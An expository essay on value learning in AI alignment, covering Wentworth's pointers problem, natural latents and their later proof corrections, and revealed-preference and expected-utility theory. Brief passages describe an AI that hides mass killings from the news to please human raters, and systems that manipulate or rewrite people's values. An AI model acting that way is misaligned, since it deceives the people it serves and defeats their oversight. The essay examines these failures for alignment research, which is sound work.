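# Identifying the variables a person values versus identifying the utility function over them

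## What separates the things a person cares about from how they weigh them?

A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person likes better. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe what people want. Some researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want) treat a person's utility function as what a machine would have to learn. Learning it involves two tasks. The first is to find the function's inputs, which are the features of the world that matter to the person, such as whether their friends are happy. The second is to find how the person ranks the possible combinations of those inputs, and how much of one good thing they would give up to get more of another.

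Two people can easily care about the same things but weigh them differently. Two members of a town council may list the same considerations for and against a new road (jobs, noise, the old trees along the route) and vote opposite ways. Knowing the list is clearly useful, but it is less obvious how much we can infer from it about how a person ranks the options. That depends on what exactly it means to have identified the variables.

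### Values as a function of latents

People don't directly perceive the things they care about. They infer from light and sound that there is a tree in front of them, or that a friend has gone quiet because something is wrong. Researchers call the resulting picture a world model, which is an agent's internal, probabilistic account of what exists and how it behaves. Some of its variables are observables, for which anyone can compare two models' predictions with data. The others are latent variables, or latents, which the person infers but never observes.

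Statisticians usually keep the word "latent" for things like intelligence, which they can only measure through proxies. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an explainer from 2026, applies it even to a ball that someone is looking at, because the eye receives only a patchwork of colour and shading, which the person assembles into "this ball" using past experience. The general concept of a ball (roughly round, flies as a unit when thrown, probably bounces) is even further from raw data. On this usage, nearly every concept in a working world model is a latent.

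John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argued that human values are a function of latent variables in the human's own world model. He represents a human as a textbook agent whose world model is a network of variables linked by cause and effect, and who assigns a utility to each way those variables could turn out. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. Real people are messier, but the idealisation is useful because the problem Wentworth describes arises even for a perfect reasoner.

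Ordinary observations support the claim. People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy, so the input to the utility function is the friend's state of mind. The inputs aren't the lowest-level variables of physics either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. A person can also care about something they will never find out. In a later review of his own essay, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If a technician leaves the names off, we have got less than we wanted, and we may never know. Expected-utility theory allows for this because the inputs to the utility function are random variables in the agent's model, and the mathematics doesn't require the agent ever to learn their values.

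Call the rule that takes the values of these latents and returns how good the outcome is the evaluation function, and write it g. Then

u(world) = g(latents).

If g is a weighted sum, its weights determine how much each latent counts relative to the others. People also use "weights" loosely to mean trade-offs of any kind.

An agent can act on g without computing it in full. Suppose utility is a sum of terms, one for each variable, and a decision affects only the third variable. Wentworth points out that the agent then needs to compare only the third term across its options. He thinks people do something similar. For example, he values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, but he never has to think about that person because almost none of his choices affect them in any way he could predict. This is some reason to doubt that people have a complete set of weights that they could report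 to an investigator.

### The pointers problem

The formula above omits a step. The function g takes latents as input, but latents belong to a person's model, which may not match what the world is made of. So we also need a map L that takes the actual state of the world and returns the values of the person's latents in that state. The full formula is u(world) = g(L(world)).

In this notation, Wentworth's pointers problem is the question of what L is. The problem is to say which things in the world, or in some other agent's model, correspond to the latents in this person's model, and what "correspond" means. He chose the name because of how latents feel from the inside. A person experiences a tree as a thing in the world that they can learn more about, not as a variable, so the variable works like a pointer, and we need to work out what it points to.

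Sometimes it points at nothing. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts then L has no value to return. In other cases the prospects look much better. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others. (Wentworth's later work on natural latents tries to say when two different models must share a concept in this way.)

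The difficulty becomes practical when someone else, such as an AI system, is supposed to help. If the system adopts the person's world model, it also adopts the person's mistakes. If it uses its own, better model, the latents that g depends on may not exist there. It also can't avoid the difficulty by asking the person to rate what they see. In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows someone pictures from various possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower when pictures of mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where no such pictures appear. The AI learns to keep mass killings out of the news because it has fitted the person's estimate of how good each world is, rather than how good the world actually is by that person's values.

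Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the essay, found the question important but not that novel, and compared it to what de Blanc had earlier called an ontological crisis, in which a single agent changes its own account of what exists and has to work out what its goals now refer to. Kosoy thought the essay should have treated the person as a learner, who starts with a range of hypotheses rather than one fixed and possibly wrong model. Kosoy's own sketch has a coarse "ontological model" with a reward function r defined on its states. Each more detailed hypothesis about the world comes with an interpretation map ι from its own states to the coarse ones, and the reward of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). This is the same decomposition, with r in the role of g and ι in the role of L. The sketch takes r as given, and Kosoy's account of how to infer it relies on the person behaving nearly optimally by their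 own lights, which is a strong assumption and has nothing to do with L.

Wentworth mainly wanted readers to take away that "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult, it's the 'pointers' part." A problem is conceptually difficult when we don't know what we are asking for, and that does seem true of L. By comparison, "which of these outcomes does she prefer?" is a clear enough question once the outcomes are well defined, but it may still be very hard to answer. One reason to think it is comes from the same essay, where Wentworth says that even a perfect reasoner's behaviour leaves their utility "severely underdetermined", for instance on the happiness of people they will never meet.

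Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) describe a similar problem in physics in *The Plan*. In their example of a gas in a box, the energy, number of particles and volume summarise everything an observer could use to predict the gas's motion after a short time. They list as an open problem that their methods might identify which variables belong in a high-level law but don't reveal much about the law itself. They have gas laws and circuit laws in mind, not preferences. An evaluation function is also a relationship between variables, though for a gas one can at least measure the relationship.

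### Demski's list

Wentworth borrowed the word "pointers" from Abram Demski, who had written about related difficulties before. After several conversations in which people seemed to take different things as the main point, Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separated the strands:

- Amplified values: people lack the processing power to evaluate options properly by their own standards, and it is hard to say even what a better evaluation would consist of.
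- Compressed pointers: nobody can write out human values in full, so designers need some small amount of information that gets a system to go and learn them.
- Identifiability: many different utility functions may fit the data on a person, even when the data are unlimited.
- Ontology mismatch: a perfect statement of someone's values would still use that person's concepts, which an AI may not have.
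- Wireheading and manipulation: a system with the task of satisfying human values, and some remaining uncertainty about them, may do best by changing the values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Goodhart's law underlies all of these. Demski argues from it that an approximate value function is almost never good enough once something optimises for it, so the details matter a great deal.

Demski reads Wentworth's essay as mostly about ontology mismatch, with some amplified values mixed in. He treats identifiability as a separate problem, and his main example is Stuart Armstrong's no-free-lunch result, which concerns telling a person's values apart from their mistakes. In the notation used here, ontology mismatch is a problem with L and identifiability is mostly a problem with g. Demski says explicitly that an AI could model human beliefs and values perfectly and still not share the human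 ontology. The more familiar case is the reverse, where someone shares a person's ontology but misjudges their values. Two siblings raised in the same house, with the same language and nearly the same concepts, can be quite wrong about each other's priorities.

Demski's working example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms. Many psychologists, he says, think it is really a set of phenomena that reinforce each other. Both views can explain the same correlations, but the one with a single hidden variable is simpler, so a mind of limited capacity has good reason to prefer it. This becomes a problem when people value the variable they introduced for convenience. An AI might track all the linked phenomena in detail without having a variable for depression as such. It would know more than the people it serves but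 have no obvious way to take "less depression" as a goal. Demski warns against letting it merely convince people that depression is gone. He would rather it use models that humans believe track the truth about what humans care about, much as a patient might trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own.

Demski's reworking of the ghost example shows that problems with L can also cause problems with g. Suppose a person explains nearly all their duties, including honesty and not murdering relatives, by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. Then they learn that there are no ghosts. They might drop the explanation but keep the duties. They might drop every value they explained that way, leaving only physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might consider each duty in turn and ask whether they would have come to hold it anyway. Each option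 is a different evaluation function over the remaining latents, and the person may not trust their first reaction to choose between them. One commenter objected that if only a few of your values take ghosts as an input, the others don't change. That seems right for most people and most mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't help the person in Demski's example, who explained nearly all their duties by ghosts.

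### Three latents and eight outcomes

A simple invented example gives a sense of the quantities involved. Its counts are basic arithmetic and don't come from any of the works above.

If twenty yes/no facts describe the state of a village, it has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible states. Someone who knew nothing about a villager's values would need a separate utility number for each one. Suppose we then discover that the villager cares about exactly three things: whether the neighbours are healthy, whether the forest stands, and whether people keep their promises. If the twenty facts settle all three, eight numbers are enough, one for each of the 2^3 combinations of yes/no answers. Two of those eight are a matter of convention, because utility has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant (a positive affine transformation) changes no choice,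 even among gambles. That leaves six free numbers instead of more than a million.

This enormous saving comes entirely from finding the inputs. The complexity has moved into L, which must specify for each of the million states whether the forest counts as standing and whether the neighbours count as healthy. This is still an improvement, because once the concepts are clear, anyone can check whether a forest stands by looking at it. Observing forests doesn't show how the villager weighs a forest against a neighbour's health.

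Leaving out ties, g could rank the eight outcomes in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 ways, and knowing the three latents rules out none of them. One of these rankings belongs to a villager who cares about exactly the right variables but wants the neighbours ill, the forest felled and every promise broken.

To get further, we need to know something about the values themselves. Suppose we know that each latent is good, other things equal. Then the outcome with all three goods ranks first, the outcome with none ranks last, and any outcome ranks above one that has only some of its goods. The three outcomes with a single good can be ordered in six ways, and each order leaves eight ways to place the outcomes with two goods, giving 48 possible rankings.

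Suppose we also know that g is a weighted sum. Each latent's weight is then the same whatever values the other latents take, so a villager who puts health above the forest when promises are broken must also do so when promises are kept. This eliminates three quarters of the remaining rankings and leaves 12. There are six possible orders of importance for the three latents, and in each order the most important latent may or may not outweigh the other two together.

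That last question is enough to produce disagreement. One villager might give health a weight of 5, the forest 3 and promises 1, while another gives them 4, 3 and 2. They care about the same things, in the same direction and in the same order of importance. Suppose they must choose between a village with healthy neighbours, no forest and broken promises, and one with sick neighbours, a standing forest and kept promises. The first villager chooses the healthy neighbours, which score 5 against 4, while the second chooses the forest and kept promises, which score 5 against 4.

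Even a full ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how far apart they are in value, and those distances matter when there is risk. A villager with weights 6, 2 and 1 ranks all eight outcomes exactly as the villager with 5, 3 and 1 does, but the two would choose differently between the forest alone for certain and a coin toss between healthy neighbours alone and nothing. With a weight of 5 on health, the coin toss is worth 2.5 and the certain forest 3, so that villager would choose the forest. With a weight of 6 on health, the coin toss is worth 3 and the certain forest 2, so the other would choose the coin toss.

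Both steps in the drop from 40,320 to 12 came from assumptions about g rather than from a good choice of variables, and neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. "Healthy neighbours are good" seems obvious, but if the latent had been "the village grows", villagers might well disagree about its sign. The weighted sum could also be false, because a villager might think that promises matter a great deal among healthy people and hardly at all during a plague.

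### What the variables do settle

If we know which latent variables a person values, we know that two worlds that agree on all of them are equally good for that person. If the neighbours are healthy, the forest stands and people keep their promises in both worlds, the villager has no preference between them, whatever else differs. Someone acting on the villager's behalf can therefore change everything else as they like. This holds only if the list is complete. If the villager also cares about the river and nobody has noticed, worlds that match on the three variables can differ a great deal in value, and the helper will think it is fine to dam the river.

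Outcomes that differ on the latents may still be equally good to the villager, and a list of the three latents doesn't show which ones are. Suppose we had something stronger than a list, the coarsest description of the world through which u still factors. This description puts two outcomes in the same class exactly when the villager values them equally. It doesn't show which of any two classes is better, or by how much. Eight classes can be ranked in 40,320 orders, and the description is consistent with all of them.

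It does, however, contain a little information about trade-offs. Suppose the weights are 5 for health, 2 for the forest and 2 for promises. Then the forest without promises ties with promises without the forest, whether or not the neighbours are healthy, and the eight outcomes fall into six classes. Someone who knew only these classes could see that the villager would accept kept promises in place of the forest as an even trade, which they could not learn from the list of three latents alone. But drawing up the classes requires knowing which outcomes the villager regards as equally good, and that is already a fact about the villager's values.

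Something similar may happen in human thinking. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the rewards a thinker attaches to outcomes, or the value they expect from actions, don't fully account for their values. On this view, the values of humans and other animals also lie partly in how they divide up the space of possibilities. If that's right, the line between L and g is less sharp in human thinking than in theory. For example, a villager who has never distinguished an old forest from a new plantation has, in effect, already counted them as equal.

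## When can a person's concepts be recovered from a different model of the world?

The map L would be easy to write down if everyone's world model had the same latents, but the latents can differ. Two models can make identical predictions about everything anyone could check and still contain very different variables, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In practice, people seem to end up with much the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings when they hear a word. Researchers also find human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers have had some success merging parts of different networks. All this suggests that shared concepts are common, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when they are guaranteed.

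### Two agents and two observables

Their setup has two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice might be a person and Bob an AI system. Both models cover two observables, X1 and X2. For an invented example, take X1 to be a photograph of a forest from the north and X2 a photograph from the south on the same day. Alice and Bob must agree on how to split the data into X1 and X2, and they must give every possible pair of photographs the same probability:

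P[X1, X2 | Alice's model] = P[X1, X2 | Bob's model].

They may disagree about everything else, and their latents may have nothing obvious in common. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* defines a latent very broadly, as anything one can add to the distribution over the observables to get a larger joint distribution, so Bob's latent could be something no human has a word for.

The first of two conditions is mediation. A latent variable mediates between two observables, X1 and X2, if they are independent given its value, so that it accounts for all the dependence between them. The standard example is a die with an unknown bias. Early rolls help us predict later ones only because they give information about the bias, so someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about later rolls from early ones.

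A latent is redundant if each observable alone is enough to determine it, so that

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

for some functions f1 and f2. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which we can read off any small patch of the frame. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

Either photograph shows whether the forest stands, so that fact is redundant over the two. It doesn't mediate between them, because both also reflect the season and the weather. Someone who knows only that the forest stands can still learn from the north picture that the south picture will have snow in it. To mediate, a latent would need to include the season, the weather and anything else the photographs share. The natural latent over a pair of observables therefore often combines several things that a person would name separately.

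### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The central theorem is that if one latent mediates between the observables and another is redundant over them, the first determines the second. In the exact case with two observables, suppose Bob's latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Alice's latent Λ′ is redundant, so it equals both f1(X1) and f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Once we know Λ, X1 carries no further information about X2, so f1(X1) carries none about f2(X2). Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ carries no further information about itself, which means it has only one possible value given Λ. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that all information shared between X1 and X2 has to go through the mediator, and the redundant latent consists of such information.

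This still works when the conditions hold only approximately. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss. Let ε_med be the mediation error, which is how much information X1 and X2 still share once we know Λ. Let ε_red be the redundancy error, the largest amount of uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing just one of the observables. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

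where the left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on their paper, derives it in a few lines from standard inequalities. The commentary adds that almost the same derivation works with Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs something) in place of entropy. That version may appeal to anyone who doubts that it makes sense to put a single probability distribution over two agents' private concepts.

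A natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, meaning that it determines every other redundant latent. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so they are the same variable up to relabelling. A one-to-one dictionary converts the values of one into the values of the other. Information theory has a closely related result. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) discusses the "common part" of several variables, which one can compute from each of them alone. A largest common part always exists, and it too is unique up to relabelling. An exact natural latent is a largest common part that also accounts for all the dependence between the variables.

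That extra requirement often fails, and then there is no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some equation f1(X1) = f2(X2) always holds and the observables are independent given the common value. In practice, interesting natural latents are nearly always approximate.

### When translation is guaranteed

If Alice and Bob agree about the observables and Bob's latent mediates, then a natural latent in Alice's model is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent, whatever else is in his model. The guarantee holds because a natural latent is redundant, and Bob's mediator determines every redundant latent.

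Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse: if Alice's latent mediates, it must be natural for the guarantee to hold. The proof depends on a trick. Bob may use X1 itself as his latent. This is a legitimate mediator, since once we know X1 there is nothing further to learn about X2 from X1. Such a Bob has memorised the north photograph and has no concept of a forest at all. If Alice's latent has to be a function of even this Bob's latent, then X1 alone must determine it. Bob could equally have used X2, so X2 alone must determine it too. Those two requirements are exactly the redundancy condition. (We do have to assume that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise a constant would pass the test, since a constant is a function of anything.)

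Finding one particular human concept inside an AI's model requires only that the concept be redundant over some observables and that the AI's latents mediate between them. The concept itself doesn't have to mediate. For example, "the forest stands" is a function of any set of latents that fully explains why the two photographs resemble each other, even though this concept leaves out the snow.

Redundancy is still hard to satisfy for much of what people value. Neither a friend's laugh on Monday nor their silence on Tuesday settles whether they are happy, and no ordinary observation settles whether the technician etched the right names on the plaque that left the solar system. The theorem doesn't guarantee translation in such cases, but translation may still succeed. The proof of the converse relies on strange Bobs who think in raw photographs, whereas a real AI system may well have a variable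 for a friend's happiness.

The requirement that Alice and Bob agree about the observables could also cause trouble. The theorem's error terms allow mediation and redundancy to be approximate, but its setup assumes exact agreement. An AI that predicts much better than people will disagree with them about many observables. It is most likely to agree with them where human predictions are already nearly as good as possible, as they are for the bulk behaviour of a gas.

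### A coin and a gas

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X1 and X2. The bias mediates exactly between them, because the flips are independent once we know it. The majority side from the first batch is approximately redundant, since the second batch usually has the same majority.

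To measure "usually", they compute how uncertain Carol remains about the first majority after seeing only the second batch, averaged over all possible second batches. The result is about 0.058 bits, which is consistent with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the first majority is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and her uncertainty is then up to one bit, so the average is roughly 0.06 bits.

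By the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. The bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits because the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. The theorem's bound is correct but loose, since calculating the uncertainty directly (which the paper doesn't do) gives about 0.04 bits.

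The majority side isn't a natural latent. Even if we know that heads were the majority in both batches, we would expect far more heads in the second batch after seeing 900 in the first than after seeing 510. The coin's bias comes closer to being a natural latent. In a similar case, Wentworth and Lorell split 1,000 rolls of a die into two halves of 500. Each half gives nearly the same estimate of the die's bias, and the halves are independent given that bias. They recommend this kind of chunking in general because their error bounds get worse as the number of separate observables grows.

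Temperature is an intuitive example. When a gas in a sealed container is at equilibrium, measuring any small region that still contains a vast number of molecules gives a very precise estimate of the temperature of all such regions, so temperature is approximately redundant. Collisions scramble the details of how molecules move, so regions that are not too close together are approximately independent once we know the temperature. If an alien physicist's model explains why measurements of one region help to predict another, then our temperature is very nearly a function of the variables in that model, even if the alien has never built a thermometer.

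### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

The theorems above concern deterministic latents, whose values are determined, at least approximately, by the observables. Earlier work used a weaker, stochastic version of redundancy, which requires only that each observable alone give as much information about the latent as both together. This may still leave the latent's value quite uncertain. A stochastic natural latent can also contain any amount of irrelevant noise. For example, if the result of a private coin toss is appended to a natural latent, the combination still meets the stochastic conditions. Wentworth and Lorell circulated a version of their paper in March 2025 that used stochastic latents, so its translation guarantee was weaker.

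It would be useful to know that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) notes that stochastic ones are fairly easy to check for in real data: we look for three variables, any two of which are independent given the third. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had offered $500 for a proof. A comment on the post with the offer, *$500 Bounty Problem*, suggests that a latent describing a coin's bias might be converted by keeping its first bit and dropping the later ones, which are mostly random.

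In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that the error would grow by at most a factor of nine. The proof relied on a lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Resampling means discarding the latent's value and drawing a new one that depends on X2 alone. The new latent satisfies one of the two redundancy conditions perfectly, and according to the lemma, its error on the other is at most nine times the original error.

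That October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a distribution in which the ratio was over ten, and later one in which it grows without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own computer searches but had attributed them to numerical error. The proof scaled all the errors down until they were tiny, then used an approximation that is valid when two distributions are nearly proportional. But the scaling did not bring the distributions any closer to proportional. After checking, Wentworth and Lorell gave a probability of more than 80% that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory."

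They were too pessimistic about the link between the two kinds of latent. Even as the lemma was failing, Gillen and Harwood had looked for counterexamples to the result it was meant to support and found none; the deterministic error was always within a factor of two of the stochastic one. On 31 October 2025, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell proved a version of the lemma with a factor of five by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages over what is likely under the true distribution, so it can miss cases that are likely only under the approximating distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence counts cases that are likely under either. Lorell wasn't sure whether it was the right measure to adopt.

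*Redux* (Lorell, 2026) published a proof of the original claim in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell described the proof itself as very unpleasant to read. A reader who had independently written out the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof covered that statement too. This check matters because AI-written proofs sometimes prove something slightly different from what people wanted.

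Contributors in the comments then cut C to 698 and later to 96, and another showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. The size of C matters in practice. Suppose two yes/no observables have a stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.001 bits. With C at 1,771, the deterministic latent could have an error of up to 1.77 bits. That bound is useless, because a latent that never varies already has an error of at most one bit here. With C at 96 the bound is 0.096 bits, and with C at 2 it would be 0.002 bits.

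Another contributor produced a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number. A stricter conjecture turned out to be false. It required the deterministic latent to have exactly the same mediation error as the stochastic one and allowed only its redundancy error to grow.

The proofs of the main theorems don't use the failed lemma, but its failure affects how often the theorems apply, because a stochastic latent found in real data is useful for translation only if there is a good deterministic one nearby.

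### No utility appears in the conditions

Even if we found exact natural latents for everything a person cares about, we would not learn anything about how the person values those things. This follows from Wentworth and Lorell's definitions by a short argument, and they don't claim otherwise.

Mediation concerns which variables are independent given which others, and redundancy concerns which variables determine which others. Both are conditions on the joint distribution of the observables and the latent, and neither involves a utility function. If two villagers have exactly the same world model but opposite utility functions, u and −u, every latent that is natural for one is natural for the other, because the test uses only the model they share. They can translate each other's concepts perfectly even though one wants the forest to stand and the other wants it felled.

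The natural latents would have been the same if we had replaced the second villager's utility, −u, with any other function of the latents, or with one that ignores the forest completely. Any method that takes only the distribution over observables as input must return the same answer for all of these people. It can help identify L, but it can't determine which g a person has, or even whether they consider a particular latent good or bad.

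This argument requires that the observables don't include the person's own behaviour. A textbook agent uses its world model to predict the outcome of each possible action, so two agents can share all those predictions and still act in opposite ways. If X1 and X2 are instead the villager's votes on felling in two successive years, predicting them requires modelling something about what the villager wants, and a latent over the votes could carry that information. Behaviour can also enter the observables less obviously. For example, photographs of a forest that the villager has looked after for thirty years partly record the villager's preferences.

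A person's concepts may well help us guess what they care about, since people draw fine distinctions where they have something at stake. Aronowitz's view that values lie partly in how we divide up possibilities suggests something similar. Concepts are much less help in working out which outcomes the person prefers, because a logger and a conservationist can both have very detailed concepts of forests. The natural-latent conditions don't use even the evidence about what a person cares about, because they take the choice of observables as given.

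Utility also doesn't affect which errors count as small. The theorem measures errors in bits, which weight possibilities by their probability. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance contributes only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so a latent that ignored it entirely could still count as an excellent approximation, even if the event was the forest burning down and the villager cared about little else. An error of 0.12 bits, as in the coin example, would allow a latent to ignore an event with a probability of about 1.6%.

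### Relabelling, scale and direction

Uniqueness up to relabelling is enough for translation, but it leaves out things that any account of someone's values needs. Temperature in degrees Celsius, temperature in kelvins, and the inverse of temperature in kelvins, which physicists use routinely, are all natural latents of the gas. Even arbitrary code names would do, as long as each temperature had its own, because independence and entropy don't depend on how we label the latent's values. So "more is better" and "utility is linear in this latent" have no meaning until we choose a coordinate. For example, more on the kelvin scale is less on the inverse one.

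This can change decisions. Suppose we have identified the size of the forest as a natural latent, and assume for simplicity that the villager's utility is linear in it. The villager can have 4 hectares for certain, or a coin toss between 1 hectare and 9.

- If the coordinate is area, the coin toss averages 5 and beats the certain 4.
- If it is the side length of a square forest (in units of 100 metres), the options are 2 for certain and a toss between 1 and 3, which are equally good.
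- If it is the logarithm of the area, the toss is worth as much as 3 hectares for certain, so the 4 hectares win.

All three coordinates describe the same natural latent. The villager has a definite preference, but we can't infer it by assuming that utility is linear, because that assumption implies a different preference in each coordinate.

When a natural latent is a bundle, relabelling can also mix its parts. Suppose the latent consists of two yes/no facts, whether the neighbours are healthy and whether the forest stands, and a villager gives them weights of 5 and 3. We could describe the same bundle by whether the neighbours are healthy and whether the two facts differ. Someone who knows either description can work out the other, so the natural-latent conditions don't favour either one. But in the second description, utility is no longer a weighted sum, because no single weight fits "the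 facts differ". If the neighbours are ill, a difference means that the forest stands, which raises utility by 3. If they are healthy, it means that the forest is gone, which lowers utility by 3. This problem goes away if each fact is a natural latent in its own right over some separate pair of observables.

Factor analysis, the method psychologists use to explain scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities, has a related difficulty. Rotating the factors, for example by replacing verbal and spatial ability with mixtures of the two, doesn't change how well the model fits the scores. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, stresses that an indeterminacy remains even when we know the number of factors and have settled the rotation. Unlike those factors, natural latents have values that the observables determine, at least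 approximately, but how to label those values remains undetermined.

An investigator could try to get a coordinate from the model itself. Neighbouring temperatures predict similar behaviour in the gas, so the investigator could arrange the latent's values by how similar their predictions are and recover the order of the thermometer, though not which end is the top. With more work, the same approach might also supply a scale. This coordinate would be a sensible way to describe the latent, but there is no particular reason for a person's utility to be linear in it, or to rise or fall steadily with it. People prefer a room at 20 degrees to one at 0 or 40, and nothing in the motion of the air molecules marks 20 degrees as comfortable.

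## If a person chooses rationally, do their choices fix the weights?

Choices are the obvious evidence for the evaluation function g, because they depend on what people want as well as on how they picture the world. For example, a person's thermostat setting shows which temperature they like, while the air in the room does not. Suppose we already know which latents a villager values, and that the villager always takes the option they expect to be best by their own standards. (Real people make mistakes, which makes g harder to recover.) How much of g an observer can recover then depends mostly on which choices the villager gets to make.

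### What purchases reveal

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from what people buy. If a villager buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they prefer the one they bought. This assumes that people buy what they prefer, and economists wanted a way to test that assumption against purchase records.

In 1967, Sydney Afriat proposed a condition now called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. It requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle A to bundle B, a person never buys B when A costs strictly less. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases meets this condition exactly when some utility function that increases with each good accounts for all of them.

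Suppose a villager has 12 coins a year to spend on clinic hours and saplings. In year one, a clinic hour costs 2 coins and a sapling costs 1, and the villager buys 5 hours and 2 saplings. In year two, the prices swap, and the villager buys 2 hours and 5 saplings. Each year, the other year's bundle would have cost only 9 coins, so each bundle is revealed preferred to the other. No utility function that increases with both goods can explain these choices.

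Now suppose the villager instead buys 2 hours and 8 saplings in year one, then 8 hours and 2 saplings in year two. Each bundle costs 12 coins in its own year and 18 in the other, so the villager never had a choice between them. These purchases pass Afriat's test, but they don't show which bundle the villager likes better. Afriat's construction looks for utilities U1 and U2 for the two bundles, and positive numbers λ1 and λ2 for what an extra coin is worth in each year, such that

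U2 ≤ U1 + 6λ1 and U1 ≤ U2 + 6λ2.

The 6 is 18 minus 12. Any values of U1 and U2 satisfy both inequalities if λ1 and λ2 are large enough, so the villager may like the clinic-heavy bundle much more than the other, much less, or equally.

Observing more purchases would narrow this down. An observer who knew what the villager would buy at every combination of prices and income could recover the whole ranking of bundles, given mild smoothness conditions. But they would still have only a ranking, because any function that puts the bundles in the same order predicts the same purchases.

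The same limit applies to the earlier villager's three latents (health, the forest and promises). Suppose an observer knows that g is a weighted sum with positive weights, and has seen the villager choose between every pair of the eight outcomes. If the villager prefers health to the forest and promises together, and the forest to promises, then health has more than half of the total weight. It could have 51% or 99%, and no further choice between guaranteed outcomes would show which.

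### Gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes. Their theorem assumes that a person can compare any two gambles and that these comparisons are transitive. A small enough probability of any outcome, however good or bad, must also be possible to outweigh, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion must never change which of them the person prefers. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, and that function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

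We can measure the utilities directly. We set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the villager is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. A villager with weights of 5 for health, 3 for the forest and 1 for promises would be indifferent between the forest alone and a one in three chance of everything.

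Each choice can halve the range in which p might lie, so seven choices locate it to within 1/128. Six of the eight outcomes need seven choices each, or 42 in total. An observer who didn't know the three latents would have to do the same for every state of the village except the best and the worst, and with about a million states that takes over seven million choices. But the villager will never face even the 42 choices in real life, because nobody can offer a lottery between a flourishing village and a ruined one. An investigator has to ask hypothetical questions, so the evidence is what the villager says they would do.

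Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have known probabilities, but Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem doesn't require them to be known. In his framework, a person chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If someone's preferences over all acts satisfy Savage's axioms, those preferences determine how probable the person considers each event and, up to a positive affine transformation, how much they value each outcome.

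With eight outcomes and only ten states, the set of all acts has 8^10 members, which is over a billion, and Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states. Some acts are also impossible, such as the one that gives the villager healthy neighbours in every state, including the state in which a plague has killed everybody.

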